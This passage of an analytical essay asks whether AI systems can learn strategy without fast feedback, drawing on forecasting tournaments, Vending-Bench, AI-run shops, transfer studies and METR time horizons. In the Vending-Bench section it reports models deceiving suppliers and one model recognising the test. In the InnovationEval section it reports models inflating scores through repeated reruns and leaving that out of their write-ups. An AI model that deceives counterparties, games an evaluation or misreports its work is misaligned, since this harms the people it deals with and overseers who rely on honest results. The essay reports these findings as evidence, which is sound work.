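This calculation uses the same 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 80 per cent chance of detection as the A/B tests, but with 1.645 in place of 1.96 because only a record above chance counts as skill. The 0.25 is the variance of a single result at even odds, and the 0.05 is the executive's advantage over chance. At ten major decisions a year, the test would take 62 years. If the success rate were 60 per cent, it would take about 150 decisions, or 15 years.

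The decisions also have to be independent. Ten shops that open during the same boom may all succeed because of the boom, in which case they provide little more evidence than one.

A learner can improve before reaching statistical certainty, but many of the lessons will be wrong. If a learner tries a 55 per cent strategy and a 50 per cent strategy 20 times each, the worse strategy will have the better record about a third of the time. More detailed results help. A profit figure, for example, contains more information than a record of success or failure.

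A company could run 620 copies of an AI negotiator at once and train one model on all the results, whereas 620 human negotiators can't merge their memories. This advantage applies to supply contracts and job offers, which companies negotiate in large numbers, but not to peace treaties, which are rare.

### Does the same limit apply to people?

People and AI systems both lack prompt, reliable feedback on strategy. A common argument is that search-and-learning systems can't learn strategy for this reason. But if poor feedback is the main obstacle, human strategists can't be very good either, and an AI system needs less skill to match them than to match a chess champion.

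The argument is strongest where cues are weak but real, because simple formulas outperformed clinicians by using weak cues consistently. It is less interesting where there are no valid cues, since a system that matched Tetlock's experts at long-term forecasting would do no better than newspaper readers.

One reply is that people need far fewer cases than machines do. Kahneman and Klein point out that fire commanders have attended many fires but have probably imagined many more over years of thinking and talking about firefighting. A crew can also learn from an explanation of why a building collapsed, without having to see it happen. Patel argues that current AI models learn far less from each example than people do.

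Like people, language models learn from the experience of others, because their training data includes a vast written record of it. That record covers more fires, lawsuits and failed companies than anyone could read about in a lifetime. This weakens the comparison with AlphaZero, which learned only from games against itself.

How much expertise a model can learn from people depends on what they have written down. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but who couldn't at first explain how. Interviewers eventually identified the signs the nurses were using. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A model trained on earlier textbooks would have lacked that knowledge. The researchers then turned their findings into a course for new nurses, and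 a model could learn from such a course too.

The written record can also be misleading. Business books celebrate leaders who followed their instincts and succeeded, but Kahneman and Klein note that many of these successes owe more to luck than to genius. A model that learns from such books learns from the misleading feedback other people received as well as from their experience.

### Training on questions with known answers

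Forecasting is a good test of the shared-limit argument because people and AI systems can answer the same questions, and events determine who was right. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The score rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says so averages 0.21, while one who says 100 per cent averages 0.30.

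Developers can avoid waiting for events by training a model on questions that have already been resolved. They give the model an old question and only the material available before the answer was known, ask for a probability, and use the Brier score to set the reward. The model can then train on thousands of past events in the time it would take to wait for a single new one.

The answer may leak, either because the event appeared in the model's initial training data or because a search returns an article that was updated later. If the answers to just one question in seven leaked to a model with a Brier score of 0.12, its score would improve to about 0.103. That gain of 0.017 is as large as the gap between the best models and top human forecasters earlier in 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated with about a year of progress.

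Leaked information about outcomes does more harm in training than in testing, because it rewards the model for remembering, which doesn't help it answer a question about next month. The model then learns under different conditions from those in which people use it. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several claims that models beat the best human forecasters, because those claims rely on tests with questions whose outcomes were already known, and many of the papers admit to leaks.

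### AI systems against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids leaks by using questions about events that haven't happened yet, as Epoch AI explains. It compares models with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. For an earlier round, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model, and 0.081 for the superforecasters.

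By July 2026, the gap had almost closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

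This comparison is open to two serious objections. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences between their questions and the models'. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the comparison measures improving machines against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute itself says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

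The other objection is that the market questions come with the current market price. A forecaster can do well by copying that price, which already reflects the judgement of many traders. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than the price they were given. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close, so their similar scores may partly reflect the same market prices.

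The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament in which professional forecasters still compete, so the objection about the frozen baseline does not apply to it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
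| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far from significant (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove the teams were equal, but the professionals' lead was significant in three of the five earlier seasons, and a gap of that size would probably have been detected again. Individual professionals took the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine a season earlier. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result depends on using the best bots.

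These results support the shared-limit argument. AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters in politics and economics, where human judgement looked hard to replace three years ago. More feedback doesn't appear to be the main reason. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh the reasoning. Torchcast, which held the top three places in ForecastBench's preliminary rankings in July, uses some models it trained itself but combines them with a similar research process.

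The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a similar explanation for changing his mind about AI. He works with an AI forecasting company, and had argued a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He still thinks models lack people's tacit sense of how things tend to go. But he now believes people often rely on judgement because proper research would take too long, and an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

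Most tournament questions are about the coming weeks and months. ForecastBench's preliminary rankings, for example, typically appear about ten days after a system enters. So AI systems have matched people at short-term forecasting, where some people have demonstrated skill, but not at the long-term forecasting at which Tetlock's experts failed.

Trading profits would be a further test, because a trader has to beat the market price and can't just copy it. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. If every price were fair, any betting strategy would have at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying its money that much. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for any particular trader's success, but a more plausible one for the most successful trader among a very large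 number. The profits could also come from reacting to news faster than other people, which is a different skill from predicting events further ahead.

### A vending machine for a year

Unlike a forecaster, a manager has to decide what to do and deal with the consequences. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests this in a simulation where a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine, and its score is its final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

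In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, at $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 had $11,182. The best models worked steadily all year and found good prices. The leading model still made only about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would make, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. That estimate is of what is possible, not of what real people made on average.

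The simulation can make a model look better than it would in a real market. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Money gained this way counts in full toward the final balance, but a real supplier could sue or warn other suppliers.

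A model can also learn the details of a published test beforehand. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the simulation and recalled from the original paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set response to price changes. This knowledge doesn't seem to have helped. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that the model placed small orders, bargained weakly, suspected that complaints and bankruptcies were part of the test, and finished twelfth.

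### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also runs real businesses with AI managers. In one early trial, Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. The company later signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 to run it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who was the only customer there on a sunny afternoon. The shop stocked board games, soap dispensers and random paperbacks. The reporter found that about five months after Luna received the money, only $60,000 was left and sales were far below the cost of running the model.

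The company's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, has done little better. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the model often costs at least as much as the day's revenue.

These trials are weak evidence about AI managers in general. They cover one shop and one café, with no similar human-managed business for comparison, and many new shops lose money at first. Human employees do the physical work, and one clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop while an AI kept a checklist. The simulation's customers respond to price, weather and the season, but it leaves out much of what a shopkeeper has to get right, such as persuading people to come in.

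The agents' specific mistakes are more informative than their losses. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the attendance policy it had written.

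These mistakes come from poor memory and from not keeping track of the physical surroundings, so better sales data would not have prevented any of them. A new human manager would avoid most of them on the first day. People also run profitable shops and cafés in both cities with feedback that is just as slow and noisy. The shared-limit argument is therefore much stronger for forecasting, where the main task is to gather and weigh written information, than for running a shop, where people have skills that the AI managers lacked.

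## Whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to the rest

Training a language model on mathematics and code might also make it better at work that no program can check, such as strategy or persuasion. If so, developers may not need an evaluator for that work. Researchers have tested this kind of transfer in small models under controlled conditions. The evidence on the largest models is less direct, because it comes from comparing their results on different kinds of task, and outsiders can't tell which part of their training produced which skill.

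### From mathematics to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used reinforcement learning to train several versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with no training as an assistant. Each version used 5,000 prompts and the same training method. The versions differed only in the kind of prompt and the source of the reward, which was either a program that checked the final answer or a reward model.

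| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics prompts, program checks answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

The first three scores are percentages of correct answers. The last is the percentage of comparisons in which a language-model judge preferred the model's reply to a reference reply, adjusted for length.

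Training on mathematics problems with checked answers raised a model's programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also raised the chat score from 4.3 to 29.9, so some skill carries over to tasks without a checker. But training on chat prompts with a reward model raised the chat score to 61.2. Another model of the same size scored only 30.3, despite training on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects.

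The gain from 4.3 may also overstate how much reasoning transferred, because an untrained model can improve at chat simply by learning to answer the question and then stop. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) is about a similar worry, that models trained with RLVR do better on other subjects partly because they have learned to put answers in the expected format. Yin and colleagues could largely rule this out on the mathematics test, where the share of badly formatted answers fell by about one percentage point while accuracy rose by eight. They have less such evidence for the chat scores. The advantage of training on chat remained after scores on a second chat test were corrected for length and formatting, but language models judged both tests and may share some of the reward model's preferences.

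The table shows that the version trained on chat did almost as well at mathematics as the version trained on checked problems, even though it was never given correct answers. It fell behind mainly on the hardest competition questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already recognise some correct reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a short period of reinforcement learning mostly brings out skills the model already had, in which case the kind of reward would matter less than it does in months of training at a large company.

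### Why the same training helps one model and harms another

Getting better at mathematics does not always make a model better at other kinds of task. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) covers more than 20 open models that were strong at mathematics, and only some of them had carried their gains over to other tasks.

Those models had different training, so the comparison couldn't isolate the cause. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding without improving everything else.

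To find out why, the researchers compared 16 answers Qwen gave before training with 16 it gave afterwards on each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and the trained model relied more on some strategies and less on others. Training did more than narrow the range, though, since about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared among the original 16 for that question.

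Cheng and colleagues turned this into a simplified theory. Training keeps the strategies that worked most widely on similar training problems, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. If *S* is the set of strategies it keeps and *M* is the set that would work on a new task, the chance of choosing a working strategy after training is

π₀(*S* ∩ *M*) / π₀(*S*),

where π₀ is the original model's probability of using the strategies in the set.

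Suppose that, on a new kind of question, a model calculates 20 per cent of the time, works through every case 30 per cent of the time and relies on resemblance to familiar situations the other 50 per cent. Mathematics training then removes the third habit and leaves the first two in the same proportion. The model's chance of success rises from 20 to 40 per cent if only calculation works on the new question, but falls from 50 per cent to zero if only resemblance to familiar situations works, as when predicting how a nervous client will react to an offer.

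Actual training stops well short of that limit. Still, the theory explains how success at mathematics can be a poor guide to success elsewhere, and it narrows the question about strategy to which habits carry over. Careful planning and checking one's own work probably help in a negotiation as well as in a proof, but a habit of looking for the one correct answer may not help in a negotiation. Both studies used small models and fairly short tasks. Frontier models train on a much wider range of problems, so their habits may be less narrow.

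### METR's long tasks and its tests of judgement

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the *time horizon* used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

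METR also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

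Models have improved at evaluation design, though. A year earlier their work was "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". This seems slightly inconsistent with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can be competent without being one METR would want to run.

Nobody has measured how fast judgement is improving, so we can't say whether it is improving more slowly than coding. Knowing that a score has crossed a threshold isn't enough to calculate a doubling time. There are also few judgement tasks, and their scores depend on what one organisation's staff find useful. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Epoch AI found that AI progress has accelerated since the release of reasoning models in 2024, but it warns that the same may not be true of tasks whose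 correctness is harder to verify.

Models can also score low for reasons other than the lack of a checker. Some tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, such as booking a flight, are easy to check. Yet in a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly.

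Outside researchers have found METR's trend more reliable than its figure for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for the 26 models analysed, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

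### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on work that the company's employees assigned to AI agents. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents' success rates ranged from 79 per cent on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 25 per cent on those that involved complex inference code, the software that runs a trained model.

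Inference code is harder for agents than its checkability would suggest. A program can time it and compare its output with the old version's, which is how AlphaEvolve sped up operations on Google's chips. Noticing that a training run has gone wrong seems to need more judgement. Inference code is probably hard because a company's codebase for it is large and intricate, and much of what an engineer needs to know about it isn't written down. A checker can detect that an agent's change failed, but it doesn't supply that knowledge.

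The doubling in seven months is substantial for messy, real work, but somebody had already chosen the tasks. In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People at the company still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

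### Is the gap between benchmarks and real work thirtyfold?

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such data discredit the most influential forecasts of AI progress. Those forecasts often extend METR's trend, or estimate a model's time horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Naam compares horizons at 80 per cent success instead of 50. For the same models, the estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

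He also gives an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's. That puts OpenAI's horizon at about 12 minutes, which may seem surprisingly short given that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks.

The two figures are compatible, because the choice of threshold has a large effect. METR assumes that the probability of success on a task of length *t* follows a curve of the form

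*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is then *h* / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, it is a quarter of *h*. If β is 0.5, it is only a sixteenth.

A success rate of 80 per cent at 12 minutes and 46 per cent at about three hours gives a β of roughly 0.57 and a 50 per cent time horizon, *h*, of about 2.3 hours. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times that. The gap is large at either threshold, but at 50 per cent it is much smaller than Naam's factor of 133. This is a rough calculation from two points, and the models and dates don't match exactly.

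The extrapolation also seems to account for part of the 133. METR measured 27 hours at 50 per cent success, and a model's 80 per cent horizon must be shorter than its 50 per cent horizon on the same tasks. An estimate of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent is therefore probably too high even for METR's kind of task, although METR's newest tasks are harder than its old ones.

Naam also considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. An employee may ask an agent to fix a bug that has a different cause than the employee thinks, or to make an unworkable idea work. If more than one task in five is like this at every length, no system can succeed 80 per cent of the time, so every system's 80 per cent horizon is zero. METR's January note makes the same point about its own benchmark, where a few broken tasks would make it impossible to measure a 99 per cent horizon.

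None of this removes the gap. METR says that its tasks are mostly well defined and need little knowledge of an existing codebase, unlike much real work. It adds that anything a program can grade can become training material, so benchmarks of this kind will tend to overstate the models' ability. OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The data don't show how much of the difference comes from the missing checker and how much from missing context. Researchers could find out by splitting a company's real tasks into four equal groups and providing tests for one, full background notes for another, both for the third and neither for the fourth.

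Naam also claims that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast, and he finds this at 80 per cent success for OpenAI between June and October. Progress looks faster in the middle of the curve, where a rise in success from 23 to 46 per cent, with the same β, means the horizon grew about sixfold in seven months, compared with about fourfold on METR's trend. Both can be true if agents have improved more at long tasks than at avoiding mistakes on short ones. People who want to hand over work without checking it need agents to make fewer mistakes on short tasks.

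### AI agents as researchers

AI research is useful for studying transfer because it involves open-ended choices but its results can often be scored numerically. In *TasteVal*, a model designs experiments for eight AI research problems and a separate coding agent carries them out. *TasteVal* measures how much computing time the model needs to reach a given score, compared with an expert. If an expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

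Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best human expert on each task, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, as models reach good results much sooner. But their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of the time taken, have doubled only every 14.6 months. The tasks were designed to give quick feedback and be easy to score.

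Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a harder test called InnovationEval. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training language models. They compared the results with the improvement from a method in a human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of that improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and seems to have been copied from older methods, while Fable 5 achieved none of the improvement.

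Both models then inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs until one did well by chance. Their reasoning shows that they knew the reruns would have this effect, and Fable 5 described them as fishing for better results. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

This result comes from a single paper's method, and newer models might do better. But it is hard to reconcile with any simple account of checkability, because the models failed at a task that a program could score. The task's feedback loop was slow and resource-intensive, and the models responded to the difficulty by exploiting the score.

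In both tests, people had chosen the problem and the score in advance. Most models did little better than chance in *TASTE*, where they had to judge research proposals without such a score.

### Ord on good questions and Lambert on engineering

The philosopher Toby Ord sees the same division in mathematics. He writes that AI systems are starting to automate proof, but that there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes him and agrees that progress has been greatest in the parts of mathematics suited to verification.

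Training could easily produce this pattern. Lean accepts a proof of a dull theorem as readily as a proof of a deep one, so a prover gets no reward for choosing the deep one. Mathematicians needed decades to find out how useful group theory was. A model could still learn to ask good questions through transfer, or by imitating mathematicians who did. Its skill at asking them would then probably rise for a while and level off below its skill at proof, much as the chat scores levelled off near 30 in Yin and colleagues' small models. It is too early to tell whether frontier models have reached such a plateau or whether few people have tested how well they ask questions.

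Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects a similar division within AI development. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he notes that much of the engineering is easy to check because training speed and cost per answer can be measured. He expects models to become superhuman at this engineering within a few years. He also thinks it reasonable to predict that AI will automate research on model architecture and the choice of initial training data in two to three years, at least for the current class of models.

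Lambert doesn't think this will dramatically change the nature of models. He expects researchers to run more experiments at lower cost, and good ideas to become more valuable because they will be easy to carry out. His view depends on ideas remaining scarce. *TasteVal* is some evidence against it, since a model chose experiments more efficiently than experts did, while *InnovationEval* is evidence for it.

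### Patel's new argument

Patel said in June that nobody could rerun an election thousands of times, and that current models learn too little from each example to manage without such repetition. In November, without withdrawing either point, he argued that AI may soon do the research needed to build a system that learns better.

Patel thinks that the persistence and breadth of knowledge that let AI solve open mathematical problems will be worth even more in AI research. In his view, mathematicians want understanding, and a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them without it, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which they can measure. Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. If the next systems can learn from a handful of examples, as people do,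 the shortage of feedback in politics or business would matter much less.

On this account, it doesn't matter much that today's models are bad at strategy, because only one skill has to be good enough and scores for it are plentiful. Patel accepts that the models are worse than people at almost everything, and gives the example that GPT-6 can't edit his videos.

His evidence that the process has begun includes a three-month study inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the study's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most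 informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The study also measured progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is made up of benchmarks chosen because they can be scored, so the doubled rate is weak evidence of faster progress on anything else.

### What the critics say is missing

Cindy Wu objected on X that someone has to define a metric before it can be improved. She thinks that turning a vague goal into a score that a system can't game is most of the work of building general AI, and that Patel took it for granted. Experience with AlphaEvolve supports her, since mathematicians repeatedly had to fix their scoring code even for exactly defined problems.

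Patel replies that AI research already has good metrics. One is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which is what initial training is meant to improve. Others measure how well a system learns, such as how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that knows only texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would be hard to pass by memorising. None of them measures whether a model can win over a hostile committee, so his argument needs a further step to cover that skill.

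One argument for carryover is that learning methods are general even when the skills they first produce are narrow. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind current language models, to improve machine translation, and it also works for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and people now use them for many other things. This argument is better than the one about metrics because it has historical support and doesn't require a model's skill at mathematics to carry over to work judged by committees. It requires only that a method found on checkable problems also work with feedback from committees, though even a method that learns efficiently still needs that feedback.

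In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, says that each new model impresses people and then starts to feel dumb after about a month. Work slows down wherever a model has poor judgement or can't check itself, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make the person a hundred times as productive. Beren Millidge of Zyphra thinks it unlikely that AI will become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark while a lasting sim-to-real gap keeps it from mattering much elsewhere, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.

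InnovationEval is the most direct test of Patel's argument so far, because it set the kind of well-scoped, measurable problem that he expects AI to solve. The agents got 15 per cent of the way. Owen and Bye note that progress has been very fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse, so repeating the test with a new paper in 2027 should be informative. If agents then match the human method and report their failures honestly, the first step of Patel's argument will look much stronger. Testing the second step would require checking whether the improved system can learn something like fundraising or contract negotiation from as few attempts as a person gets.
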